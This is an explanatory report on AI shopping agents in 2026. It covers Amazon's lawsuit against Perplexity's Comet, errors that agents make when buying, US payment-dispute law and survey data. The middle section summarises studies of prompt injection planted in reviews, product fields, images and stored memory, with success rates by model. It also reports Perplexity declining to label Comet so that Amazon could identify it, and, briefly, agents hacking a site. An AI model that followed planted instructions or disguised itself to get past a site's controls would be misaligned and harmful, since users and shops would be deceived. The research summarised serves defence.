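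Amazon alleges in its lawsuit that Perplexity's Comet is disguised as Google Chrome, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* (2025). Some resemblance is normal because Comet is built on Chromium, the open-source software that Chrome also uses. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify the assistant, which is more telling than the resemblance.

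An agent acting for a signed-in customer can still run into all these obstacles. It could satisfy the identification rule by signing its requests with Web Bot Auth, but that would make it easier for Amazon to refuse. As long as Amazon turns away agents that identify themselves, other agents have a reason to hide. Walmart's Gateway, by contrast, offers some benefit to agents that identify themselves.

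### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity argued for about a year before going to court. In November 2024, a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro" placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Returns were one problem, because the order belonged to Perplexity's account rather than the customer's. Kaba wrote that Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies reached terms.

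Comet works differently because it uses the customer's own account. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, gives the process as the appeals court understood it:

1. The user asks Comet's Assistant to find a product on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of what the browser is showing and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for the next step, such as which link to open.
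4. The browser on the user's computer follows the instructions and requests the next page from Amazon.

Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without permission, or went beyond the permission it had, and obtained information in doing so. Amazon also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, which was easy because it had spent money tracking and blocking Comet.

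Amazon argued that Perplexity had trespassed by going where Amazon had expressly told it not to go, and that using "code rather than a lockpick" made no difference (Insurance Journal (2025)). Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying. It mainly argued that a customer has the right to use her own account and to choose the software that helps her do it. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper, which Safari doesn't do.

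On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that would have barred Comet from shopping on Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

Perplexity argued in its appeal brief that the injunction would let internet platforms use criminal laws to block competing technology that their own users had chosen to install (PPC Land, *Perplexity fights back*, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. News publishers supported Amazon (Tobitt, *US publishers back Amazon in AI agent access dispute with Perplexity*, 2026). They have their own stake in the case because an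 agent in a subscriber's browser can also read articles behind a paywall.

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the case could be seen as a user giving Perplexity a key and Perplexity then entering Amazon's computers. He said much of the case depended on finding the right analogy (Stockopedia, carrying a Reuters report). Another judge, John Hinderaker, said the law dated from 1986 and was "not really built" for AI.

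### Why the appeals court ruled for Perplexity

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The three judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers when the Assistant shops there.

They started from the word "whoever" in the CFAA, which they read as meaning a person or an organisation, and reasoned that the Assistant is neither. They wrote, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

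The judges thought Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers through its tool, because Perplexity's servers only received screenshots and sent instructions to the user's browser. Amazon's own expert had conceded that Perplexity sent no direct requests, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*. Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason.

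Amazon had a decent precedent. The Ninth Circuit had earlier held Power Ventures liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook blocked it and demanded that it stop. Amazon had also blocked Comet and sent a demand letter. But according to Ropes & Gray, the court in the earlier case mainly considered whether Power Ventures had permission, and assumed without much analysis that it had accessed Facebook's computers. Perplexity won on the question of whether it had accessed Amazon's computers.

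The judges also worried about ordinary users. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, so if using an agent against Amazon's wishes counted as hacking, a customer who asked Comet to buy a kettle might be committing a crime. When a criminal law is ambiguous, courts generally choose the reading that favours the defendant.

The court also called Amazon's security argument "weak" because Amazon had supplied little evidence that the Assistant created security risks, according to *Agentic AI*, by the law firm Bristows. The worry did have some basis, since Kaba's letter had cited published attacks on Comet, including one in which a single click could make the browser steal data. After the hearing, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Bristows wonders whether the judges would have seen the argument differently if that had happened earlier.

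The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. They also left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws.

The August ruling may not protect Muse or OpenAI's dots either. Comet runs on the customer's computer, whereas Muse and the dots use browsers in the cloud, on machines that Meta and OpenAI provide. Ropes & Gray expect that a court might decide differently if an agent's servers contacted a shop directly. Meta could reply that the customer is still in charge and is just borrowing a remote computer. That seems reasonable, but the ruling doesn't settle it, because the browser's location was central to the court's decision.

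### The case in December 2026

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to have a larger group of judges rehear the case. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse. In it, Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. Constantin writes that the amended complaint relied on contract law instead of hacking law.

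The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how the Assistant works, because the August decision assumed that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. If Amazon proved that they did, Perplexity would lose its best argument.

The contract claim may be easier for Amazon to win. The data company hiQ won an appeal against LinkedIn when the Ninth Circuit held that copying public profiles was not hacking, but a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. According to Ropes & Gray, the dispute ended with a judgment for LinkedIn that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

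Perplexity can still argue, along the lines of IAPP's analysis, that Amazon's terms for agents bind customers, not browser makers. But Perplexity managed its own Amazon accounts in 2024, and whoever opened them presumably accepted Amazon's conditions. A court would have to decide whether that agreement covered Comet, which Perplexity released later and uses other people's accounts.

Customers face some legal uncertainty too. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could sue users, now that the court has identified them as the ones accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon would have little to gain from suing its shoppers, and it doesn't appear to have tried.

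At the end of November, the case was back before the lower court without a final judgment, according to Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026). No injunction prevented Comet from shopping on Amazon during the holiday season. Amazon was still free to block Comet by technical means if it could recognise the agent.

### Advertising and customer data

Amazon publicly cites transparency, security and the quality of the shopping experience as its reasons for keeping outside agents out. It also has advertising revenue at stake, which TechSpot puts at $68 billion in 2025, or around 10% of Amazon's total revenue.

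Much of this money comes from brands that pay for a better position in Amazon's search results. A person looking for a blender may see several sponsored ones before the first ordinary result, and may buy one of them. An agent told to find the best-reviewed blender under $90 can ignore who paid for the top position. If it clicks on a sponsored listing anyway, the brand may have to pay even though no human saw its product.

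If agents handled 5% of the shopping on Amazon, advertising to them was worthless, and Amazon's advertising income fell in proportion, it would lose about $3.4 billion a year. The loss would probably be smaller, since some advertisers would find ways to reach agents, as Walmart has already proposed. But Amazon would lose advertising income even when agents bought from Amazon, so steady orders would not fully make up for it.

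Amazon also has reason to be cautious because outside agents can reduce the customer data it collects. Kaba wrote that Amazon chooses what to show people partly based on their browsing and shopping history. When a customer looks at six blenders and buys one, Amazon also learns from the five she rejected. When Muse makes the comparison, most of that information goes instead to Meta, which competes with Amazon for advertisers.

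Perplexity argued in its appeal that Amazon had a commercial motive, which was to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Perplexity benefits if the judges believe this, but the sums involved make it plausible.

How Amazon treats agents that identify themselves helps separate its motives. If disguise were its main concern, it should be more willing to admit these agents. OpenAI signed the requests of its earlier browser agent, Operator, and many of the bots that Amazon's robots.txt file excludes announce their names. Yet TechSpot reported in September that Amazon was working to block agents from OpenAI and Google. That suggests an agent wouldn't get in just by identifying itself. Security could still explain some of these refusals, because an agent that identifies itself can still be misdirected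 by planted instructions.

Amazon has never promised to admit every agent that identifies itself. In his statement, Hendrickson asked agents to respect a shop's decision about whether to participate, whatever the reason. Kaba also invited AI companies in his letter to discuss how they could improve Amazon customers' experience, so Amazon may eventually admit some agents on terms that protect its advertising.

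Kitson notes that few consumers currently use agents to shop and expects blocking agents to have only a small effect on Amazon's total sales. The effect would grow if Muse's users started buying products such as dishwasher tablets from Walmart because their agent could complete the order there.

### Amazon's agents and other people's shops

In 2026 Amazon combined Rufus, its shopping chatbot, with Alexa, its voice assistant, to form Alexa for Shopping. Amazon had told investors in October 2025 that Rufus was on course to add more than $10 billion to annual sales. A customer who gets used to asking Muse for shopping advice needs Alexa less.

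The charge of inconsistency mostly concerns Buy for Me, which Amazon began testing in April 2025. It lets customers buy products Amazon doesn't sell. If only the chess shop stocks the wooden set, Amazon's app can show the shop's listing with a "Buy for Me" button. The customer confirms her address and card in the app, and Amazon's agent fills in the checkout on the shop's website. The shop ships the set and handles any return.

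Muse does much the same thing, so Amazon was sending an agent to other companies' shops while keeping outside agents out of its own. In January 2026 some small shops complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. A few found out only when orders arrived from email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon".

Amazon answered that any business could leave the programme by sending an email, and that it promptly removed those that asked. This fits the principle Hendrickson stated in September. Amazon would remove a chess shop's listing if the shop asked, but Meta refused when Amazon asked it to remove Amazon's shop. The email addresses also gave shops some indication of who placed the orders, which Amazon says Muse did not provide.

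That distinction is fair, but it doesn't settle the complaint. Amazon objected that Meta never told it Muse would use its shop, and several small shops said the same about Amazon. A shop can't opt out of a programme it doesn't know it's in. Amazon also has staff who can detect an unfamiliar agent within days, while the owner of a chess shop may learn about Buy for Me from a puzzling order. Amazon would have a stronger case if it asked shops for permission first.

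### Whether a dot could buy on Amazon

A dot with ChatGPT Wallet probably could not normally buy from Amazon during the 2026 holiday season. Amazon's general policy excluded outside agents, and TechSpot named OpenAI among the companies whose agents Amazon was trying to block. Neither Amazon nor OpenAI appears to have announced an exception for dots.

OpenAI and Amazon had reasons to make a deal. In March, Forrester suggested that together they might already have won the consumer market for agentic commerce. But an alliance between them doesn't by itself give OpenAI's agents access to Amazon's store.

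Kitson and TechSpot wrote a few days before OpenAI launched dots and seven weeks before it launched the Wallet, and no published test seems to show what happened when a dot tried to place an Amazon order in November or December. Amazon's detection may also be imperfect, as its experience with Comet showed, so an occasional dot could have got through.

The Wallet wouldn't have helped, because a dot that Amazon has blocked never reaches the payment form. Amazon also generally requires shoppers to sign in, so the dot would need access to the customer's account. Amazon's complaints about Muse show that it objects to such access.

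A customer who wanted something from Amazon could still ask her dot to compare products using reviews and other information from elsewhere on the web, but she would have to place the order herself in Amazon's app.

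## What happens when an agent buys the wrong thing

An agent that gets past a shop's defences can still buy the wrong thing. Suppose a user asks her agent for a navy winter coat in medium, for no more than $200. It could let her down in four ways:

- It misreads the request and orders a large.
- It understands the request but chooses badly, paying $180 when the same coat costs $165 elsewhere on the page.
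- A seller, or text that someone has planted on a page, manipulates it into picking a particular coat.
- Someone else takes control of it and orders a coat for himself.

The Wallet's per-purchase approval and Walmart's spending cap help with some of these failures much more than others.

| Failure | What approval catches | What a cap limits | What neither prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread request | Mistakes that are easy to see on the screen, such as two coats instead of one | The cost of a mistake | A wrong detail that the user overlooks, on an order within the cap |
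| Bad choice | Very little, because the user sees the chosen coat but not the rejected ones | How much she can overpay | A slightly worse or dearer coat than she could have had |
| Manipulation | An odd product, shop or price | The cost of a manipulated order | A plausible coat that a seller steered the agent towards |
| Takeover | A purchase by someone who can't pass the security check | The thief's spending, though possibly only per order | Theft of personal data, or purchases with a card saved at another shop |

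### Agents that choose badly

Most of the evidence comes from simulated shops, where researchers know the right answer and nobody loses money. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. The agent took a screenshot of the page and picked one product.

In some tests, the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or was rated slightly higher. When the price gap was small, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest one about 9% of the time. When one product's rating was 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4.1 chose a different product in 15.1% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7%. Bigger gaps led to fewer mistakes. The newest models in the study almost never broke an explicit instruction about budget, colour or brand.

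A product's position on the page also affected the agents' choices. To measure this effect, Allouah and colleagues shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings and badges. They fitted a conditional logit model, which gives each listing a score *U* and a chance of selection proportional to *e*<sup>*U*</sup>. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a listing from the bottom row to the top added 1.22 to *U*, which multiplies *e*<sup>*U*</sup> by about 3.4.

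With eight identical products, an unbiased agent would pick each one 12.5% of the time. By these estimates, Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the product in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and the one in the second column of the top row about 27% of the time. GPT-4.1 was more likely to pick products in the first column instead.

Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped. The bias also persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a screenshot, so buying through a protocol probably wouldn't remove it.

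*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, describes a simulated market in which customers' agents dealt with agents representing restaurants and contractors. The customers' agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely waited to compare it with later offers.

In the restaurant market, customers did worse when their agents got 100 search results instead of three, even though agents are supposed to be good at comparing more options than a person would bother with. Consumer welfare, the value of what customers got minus what they paid, fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better on its normal settings.

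### Agents that misread the request

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested seven newer models on 662 shopping tasks based on real Amazon products, using requests that leave things out, as real ones usually do. The agent could find some of the shopper's needs in the request and others in a stored profile, but had to ask questions to learn the rest. It then had to recommend one product within 100 steps. A recommendation counted as correct if it was the target product or met every requirement.

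Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 57.1% correct, followed by GPT-5.4 with 47.0%. The weakest model got 19.5%. Unfinished tasks and wrong products both count as failures in these figures, but a shopper would much rather buy nothing than the wrong product. Opus 4.6 finished 84.6% of its tasks, so it recommended a wrong product in about 27.5% of all tasks. GPT-5.4 nearly always finished, and recommended a wrong product in about 52%.

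The models were worst at meeting requirements that the shopper had not stated in the request. GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the requirements in the request, but only about 70% of those in the profile or in the shopper's answers. Almost every model opened the profile, so the problem was mostly that they didn't use the information properly. For example, an agent could order a large after reading that its user wears a medium.

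Asking more questions didn't solve this. GPT-5.4 asked a question in every task and Opus 4.6 in only 10–20% of them, but they did about equally well on the hidden needs. Being explicit about what you want seems to help more. Average accuracy across the seven models fell from 51.8% when the request implied at most one need without stating it to 27.2% when it implied three or more.

Du and colleagues designed these tasks to be hard, so an agent reordering dishwasher tablets should make far fewer mistakes. Three other studies give examples of what the mistakes look like:

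- *Shopping Companion* (2026) includes an agent with a $21 budget for a notebook, cereal and whiskey. It applied a half-price voucher to its $29.19 basket and reported a total of $14.60. The voucher was valid only for goods from a single shop, and the three items came from three shops.
- In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), a customer asked for "some shirts n sneakers", and the agent bought them but also bought far too much. Another agent described liquorice as slightly crunchy when the catalogue called it chewy.
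- *RealWorldShop* (2026) reports agents that kept recommending products after the shopper had changed her mind, or claimed without evidence that an accessory was compatible.

A shopper would probably notice the extra shirts and the missing discount on an approval screen, because both change the total. But they wouldn't notice the liquorice or an incompatible phone case, since the product's name and price would look right.

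### Sellers and planted text

Some manipulation of shopping agents is ordinary marketing, such as rewording a product description. Allouah and colleagues gave an AI model a product's description and its competitors' sales shares, and told it to rewrite the description without inventing features. Products with rewritten descriptions gained 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points of market share on average, depending on which model was shopping. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one mousepad gained 21.8 points when GPT-4.1 was the shopper.

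Prompt injection by a seller or reviewer is more serious. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a working copy of an online shop. The study paired each of two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran 264 attacks three times on each of the four combinations. Most of the attacks used fields that ordinary sellers and reviewers can fill in, such as reviews, ratings and product details.

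These planted attacks succeeded in 41.7% to 68.6% of runs, depending on the combination. Attacks aimed at the user worked about half the time, but disrupted the shopping task in fewer than 19% of runs. The user would often still get a coat and would have no obvious reason to suspect that someone else had influenced the choice.

Attacks that promoted a product similar to the one the user wanted succeeded 71% of the time with BrowserUse and 79% with NanoBrowser. When the promoted product came from a different category, the rates fell to 31% and 28%. Per-purchase approval is therefore a weaker safeguard against the attacks that succeed most often, because a user who asked for a coat would notice a blender on the approval screen but not the second-best coat.

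Pictures can mislead agents too. When Wang and colleagues added false promotional claims to the image of a 15-pack of Diet Pepsi, agents chose it 77% of the time, up from 10%. Giving the pack a low rating reduced this to 23%.

Newer models vary a great deal. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that planted instructions succeeded 62.2% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 42.9% against GPT-5.4 and 0% against Claude Opus 4.6. The last figure may slightly overstate Opus's resistance, since the researchers had tuned the attacks on GPT-5.1 and attacks tuned on Opus might succeed more often.

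Personal agents also remember things between tasks. *Bad Memory* (2026) planted a brand preference in an agent's stored instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the preference as an attack, refused to follow it and warned the user, but left it for the user to delete, so it remained in later sessions. A user who ignored the warning would be relying on the model to refuse every time.

These studies show that the choice of model can matter as much as the payment controls. Their percentages are not estimates of how often shoppers' agents made mistakes in December 2026, because none of the studies tested dots or Muse and newer models had come out by then.

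Restricting where an agent can shop would also help. In June, Visa said that OpenAI's agents would be able to use customers' cards only at merchants OpenAI had approved, according to Global News. That would stop a manipulated agent from paying a scam site, but not from buying an inferior coat at a real shop. The launch descriptions of the Wallet don't mention a list of approved merchants, which would fit poorly with a wallet meant to work at any shop's checkout.

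### An agent under someone else's control

A thief who signs in to the user's account can give her agent his own instructions, but he would still have to pass the Wallet's fingerprint or face check to pay. If he has her password but not her phone, he can fill a basket but should not be able to buy anything.

Walmart's cap offers less protection. The thief could order a $180 coat under a $200 cap. If the cap applies to each order, the thief could keep ordering until the user noticed and deleted the agent's profile.

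Payment controls don't protect anything else the agent can reach. A dot or Muse may have access to email, a calendar and delivery addresses, and a thief could take all of these without buying anything.

### Whether people check what they approve

No published study appears to have measured how carefully people read an approval screen before letting an agent buy something. Evidence from an older kind of prompt is discouraging. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list of permissions when installing a phone app.

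A shopping approval should get more attention than that because the user is spending her own money and understands the price, but she can still easily overlook a wrong size.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa expected customers to approve most agent purchases themselves at first. Jack Forestell, a Visa executive, suggested that trust would come from doing this many times. But repetition can also make people careless, so it is hard to tell whether someone who has approved 50 orders in a row has good reason to trust her agent or has stopped reading the orders.

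Suppose an agent gets one order in 20 wrong and its user catches 80% of the mistakes. Over 100 orders, the agent makes five mistakes and the user misses one. If the user becomes less attentive and catches only 40%, she misses three, even though the agent's error rate hasn't changed.

A screen that compares the order with the original request and highlights the differences might help more than asking people to concentrate. For example, it could show "you asked for medium, this is large" above the button. However, an agent that misunderstood the request might also get the comparison wrong.

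### What US law says about an agent's order

If the wrong coat arrives, the user's rights depend on whether she has a contract with the shop, whether the charge was authorised, and whether the bill contains an error.

A shopper whose AI agent buys the wrong thing almost certainly still has a contract with the seller. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an "electronic agent" helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted, allows software to make a contract even if no human reviewed what it did. Both laws long predate AI agents, but the definition of an electronic agent is broad enough to include them.

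When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, it described ChatGPT as acting as "the user's AI agent". That phrase also fits the view that the user is the buyer, though it wouldn't decide a lawsuit.

Under UETA, a shopper who makes a mistake when dealing with a shop's automated system, such as typing 11 instead of 1, can cancel the purchase if the system gave her no chance to correct the error. She must tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. This rule probably doesn't cover a mistake by her own agent, and the Wallet's approval screen also gives her a chance to correct one.

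The shopper could still rely on the general law of mistake, but she would usually have to show that the shop knew or should have known that something was wrong. An order for 40 identical coats might be enough to show this, but a single coat in size large wouldn't be.

The next question is whether the charge was authorised. The Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, and card companies often waive even that. The limit applies only if all of the following are true:

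- Someone other than the cardholder used the card.
- That person had no actual, implied or apparent authority to use it. Apparent authority means that the cardholder's own conduct made it reasonable for others to think the person had permission.
- The cardholder received no benefit.

The Fair Credit Billing Act gives her a separate right to dispute billing errors, including charges for goods that she didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. She has to write to the card issuer within 60 days after it sent the first bill showing the error. The issuer must acknowledge her letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. It can't try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime.

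She may also be able to withhold payment from the issuer if she has a valid claim against the shop, for example because the coat is defective. She must first try to settle the problem with the shop, and this right is subject to limits on the price and the shop's location. None of this helps her if the shop did nothing wrong.

Debit cards come under a different law, which protects customers less. A customer who waits too long to report a stolen card can lose $500 or more. If she gives someone else her card and that person spends more than she allowed, she is generally liable until she tells the bank to stop the payments.

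### Why an approved order is hard to call unauthorised

A coat purchase that the user approved in the Wallet fails nearly every part of the test for unauthorised use. She confirmed it with her face or fingerprint, so she can hardly argue that someone else made it without authority. She also received a coat, even if it doesn't fit.

Her argument is a little better under a Walmart cap, because she never saw the order. But she allowed the agent to spend up to $200 without asking her, and $180 is within that limit. She could argue that she only authorised a medium, but the cap doesn't specify a size.

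*Martin v. American Express* (1978) suggests how a court might treat an AI agent's wrong purchase. A cardholder had lent his card to a business associate and, by his account, told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the $50 limit on liability for unauthorized use didn't apply, because the cardholder had voluntarily let the associate use the card.

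Courts elsewhere don't have to follow that decision, and it involved a business associate, not an AI agent. If an agent spent $180 under a $100 Walmart cap, the customer would have a stronger case than Martin did. Walmart enforces the cap itself, so it could hardly claim it thought the agent was allowed to spend more.

Under the Wallet, a user would have her strongest case if the order differed from what she approved. If the screen listed a medium and the dot ordered a large, she could fairly say she never authorised the purchase. The Wallet's record of her approval would be valuable evidence, as would a signed mandate under AP2.

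The record might not settle everything, though. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready shops' websites are for agents, points out that only the agent has a record of the terms shown at the time of purchase. If the shop's page said "final sale" when the agent ordered the coat and the shop later removed those words, nobody else may be able to prove what the agent saw.

Visa plans to judge agents' purchases by the same basic rules as any other transaction, including whether the consumer really intended to buy, according to Global News. Intent is hard to determine when an agent orders the wrong size, because the user meant to buy a medium coat but also meant to approve the order on her screen.

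### A $180 coat in the wrong size

Suppose a user wanted a medium coat but received a large. She paid $180 by credit card, including tax and delivery. Her options depend mostly on who made the mistake.

| What went wrong | Did the shop send what the order listed? | The user's strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ordered a large | Yes | A return under the shop's policy |
| The order was for a medium, and the shop packed a large | No | A refund from the shop or, if it refuses, a billing-error dispute |
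| The shop's page described a large coat as a medium | Only in name | A refund or a dispute, because the coat doesn't match its description |
| A thief ordered the coat through her agent | Yes | An unauthorised-use claim |

The case where the agent ordered a large is the most awkward, because the shop has done nothing wrong.

With the Wallet, the user approved the order, though it's unclear from the launch descriptions whether the screen has to show the size. She has to ask the shop to take the coat back. US law gives shoppers no general right to return something just because they bought it online, so whether she can return it depends on the shop's policy. If the shop accepts returns but charges $12 for postage, she loses $12. If the coat was a final sale, she may have to keep it.

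If the shop refuses, she can go to her card issuer. OpenAI promises that users keep their card's existing protections for "eligible disputes", and Newsroom America gives a defective item as an example. A large coat isn't defective if the order was for a large, so the issuer may reject the dispute immediately.

If the issuer accepts the dispute, it normally gives the user a temporary credit and begins a chargeback. The card network passes the claim to the shop's bank, which usually takes the $180 from the shop. The shop can then contest the claim by sending the order for a large and proof of delivery. If they still disagree, the network can decide. The shop would probably win this dispute, and the $180 would go back on the user's bill.

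If Muse bought the coat from Walmart under a $200 cap, the user may only learn about it from Muse's order list or when the parcel arrives. With a $100 cap, Walmart should have asked her first. She is better off in one respect, because Walmart has said that its normal returns process applies when an agent doesn't act as intended. For most people, that would resolve the problem.

If the return failed, she could dispute the charge with the issuer of the card saved in her Walmart account. She would have the same difficulty as the Wallet user, because Walmart sent what her agent ordered and she had allowed the agent to order it.

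The launch descriptions of the Wallet and Walmart's plan leave several questions open:

- Neither establishes who pays for return postage when the agent made the mistake.
- Neither OpenAI nor Walmart appears to promise a refund from the agent's maker.
- OpenAI has not explained whether a shop or an issuer can get the approval record during a dispute.
- It is unclear whether the Wallet's security check makes the issuer responsible for fraud losses instead of the shop. Some existing online card checks do this.
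- Walmart hasn't explained who bears the loss if its own system lets an agent exceed the cap.

American Express has promised to cover certain agent errors, so a user who paid with one of its cards may have another option. This could fill the biggest gap in the ordinary rules, which is mistakes that aren't the shop's fault. But it is unclear whether the promise would cover a wrong size that the user had approved.

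### How banks and regulators responded

Banks objected as soon as Visa and OpenAI announced their partnership in June. They worried that agents would overspend or buy the wrong items and that customers would dispute the charges, according to Quartz. Their biggest concern was who would be responsible for fraud when an agent used a cardholder's account.

*AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that by October, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab were blocking outside agents from moving customers' money, though agents could still read account information. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the company blocked a double-digit number of unauthorised agent logins each week, a tiny number for a firm with millions of customers.

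This policy affects transfers out of bank and brokerage accounts, which are usually harder to reverse than card payments. JPMorgan Chase could refuse an agent's request to send $180 from a customer's current account for the coat, but still approve the same amount on her Chase credit card through the Wallet.

Cross writes that shops bear the cost of disputed agent purchases by default, because the card networks wrote their rules for human buyers. This fairly describes many online fraud claims, but it is too broad for the coat dispute, because a shop can contest a chargeback and has good evidence if it sent exactly what the agent ordered.

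The payments company FIS proposed giving each agent its own virtual card, with a spending limit, a list of permitted shops and an expiry date. This would reduce the damage from a takeover or a scam site, but it wouldn't stop an agent from buying a coat in the wrong size from a permitted shop.

Regulators have said more about the companies that build and run agents than about refunds for shoppers. The Monetary Authority of Singapore published guidelines on 7 October that take effect a year later. Cross reports that banks running payment agents will have to keep an inventory of them, assess their risks and show that the board oversees them.

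US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that AI developers should not be exempt from liability for what their systems do. On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend liability for computer crime to developers and operators whose agents cause damage by hacking. The bill might matter to a shop that an agent hacked, but it wouldn't help a customer whose agent ordered the wrong size.

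## How many people shopped with AI that season

About a quarter of US online shoppers planned to start their 2026 holiday shopping on an AI platform, but AI agents appear to have placed less than 1% of online orders. Most people who used AI that season used it to decide what to buy and then made the purchase themselves.

### Where shoppers planned to start

In August 2026, the consulting firm Bain asked Americans where they would begin their holiday shopping. Among online shoppers, 24% named generative AI platforms such as ChatGPT, Claude and Google Gemini, up from 17% in October 2025 (*2026 Holiday Shopping Outlook*, 3 September 2026).

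The 2026 survey had 1,105 respondents and the 2025 one had 950. In samples of that size, chance can move each result by about 2.5 percentage points in either direction, so the seven-point rise is probably real. However, the surveys took place at different times of year, and people may answer differently in August, before they have bought any presents.

Respondents could choose several starting points. In 2026, 71% chose Amazon, 60% chose the websites of retailers or brands, and 24% chose AI. These add up to 155%, so many people chose more than one, and some of those who planned to start on ChatGPT probably planned to start on Amazon too. AI doesn't seem to have taken many shoppers from the older starting points, since Amazon fell only two percentage points from 2025 and the websites of retailers or brands gained nine.

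A further 13% planned to use a retailer's own AI agent, such as Walmart's Sparky or Amazon's Alexa for Shopping.

Neither publication compares AI platforms with search engines or breaks the 24% down by age. Bain's 2025 results offer limited evidence on both. In Bain's *Agentic AI poised to disrupt retail* (2025), 30% of online shoppers planned to start with Google's AI-enabled search, nearly twice as many as planned to start on an AI platform.

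Chain Store Age reported that the 17% who planned to start on an AI platform in 2025 "includes 52% of millennials". This probably means that millennials made up about half of the group. Millennials are roughly a quarter of American adults, so if half of them had planned to start on an AI platform, hardly anyone else could have. Among people who already shopped with generative AI, the age differences were small: 63% of millennials and 59% of Gen Z used it for advice and help with decisions, compared with 58% overall.

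Holiday plans also differ from ordinary habits. In a Bain analysis that followed the 2025 survey, only around 8% of US consumers said they began their online shopping with a generative AI chatbot, Retail Times reported. More than 50% started with Google search and nearly 70% with Amazon. Chatbots may be better suited to gift shopping than to everyday shopping, because people often don't know what to get. But some of the people who told Bain they would start with AI probably opened Amazon out of habit.

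### Why other surveys found 65% or more

Several surveys found that far more people planned to use AI for holiday shopping. Most of the gap comes from differences in the questions, because "use AI while shopping" covers much more than starting with AI.

| Survey | What people planned to do | Share | Sample and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bain | Begin holiday shopping on a generative AI platform | 24% | Online shoppers in a US survey of 1,105 people, August 2026 |
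| Bain | The same | 17% | Online shoppers in a US survey of 950 people, October 2025 |
| Deloitte | Use generative AI for holiday shopping | 33% | 4,270 consumers, 27 August to 5 September 2025 |
| Survey in CPA Practice Advisor | Use AI for holiday shopping | 65% | Consumers, reported August 2026 |
| Impact | Use AI while shopping this holiday season | 69% | US consumers, reported September 2026 |
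| Microsoft | Use AI tools to brainstorm gifts, research products, compare options and find deals | Nearly 75% | Consumers, for the 2026 season |

The Deloitte result comes from MediaPost's *Data Shows AI Influencing Holiday Shopping As Consumers Spend Less* (2025). The 65% figure comes from O'Bannon's *65% of Consumers Say They Will Use AI for Holiday Shopping* (2026), and Impact's 69% comes from EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026). Microsoft published its own findings in *Trends to help you win holiday 2026* (2026), a guide for advertisers.

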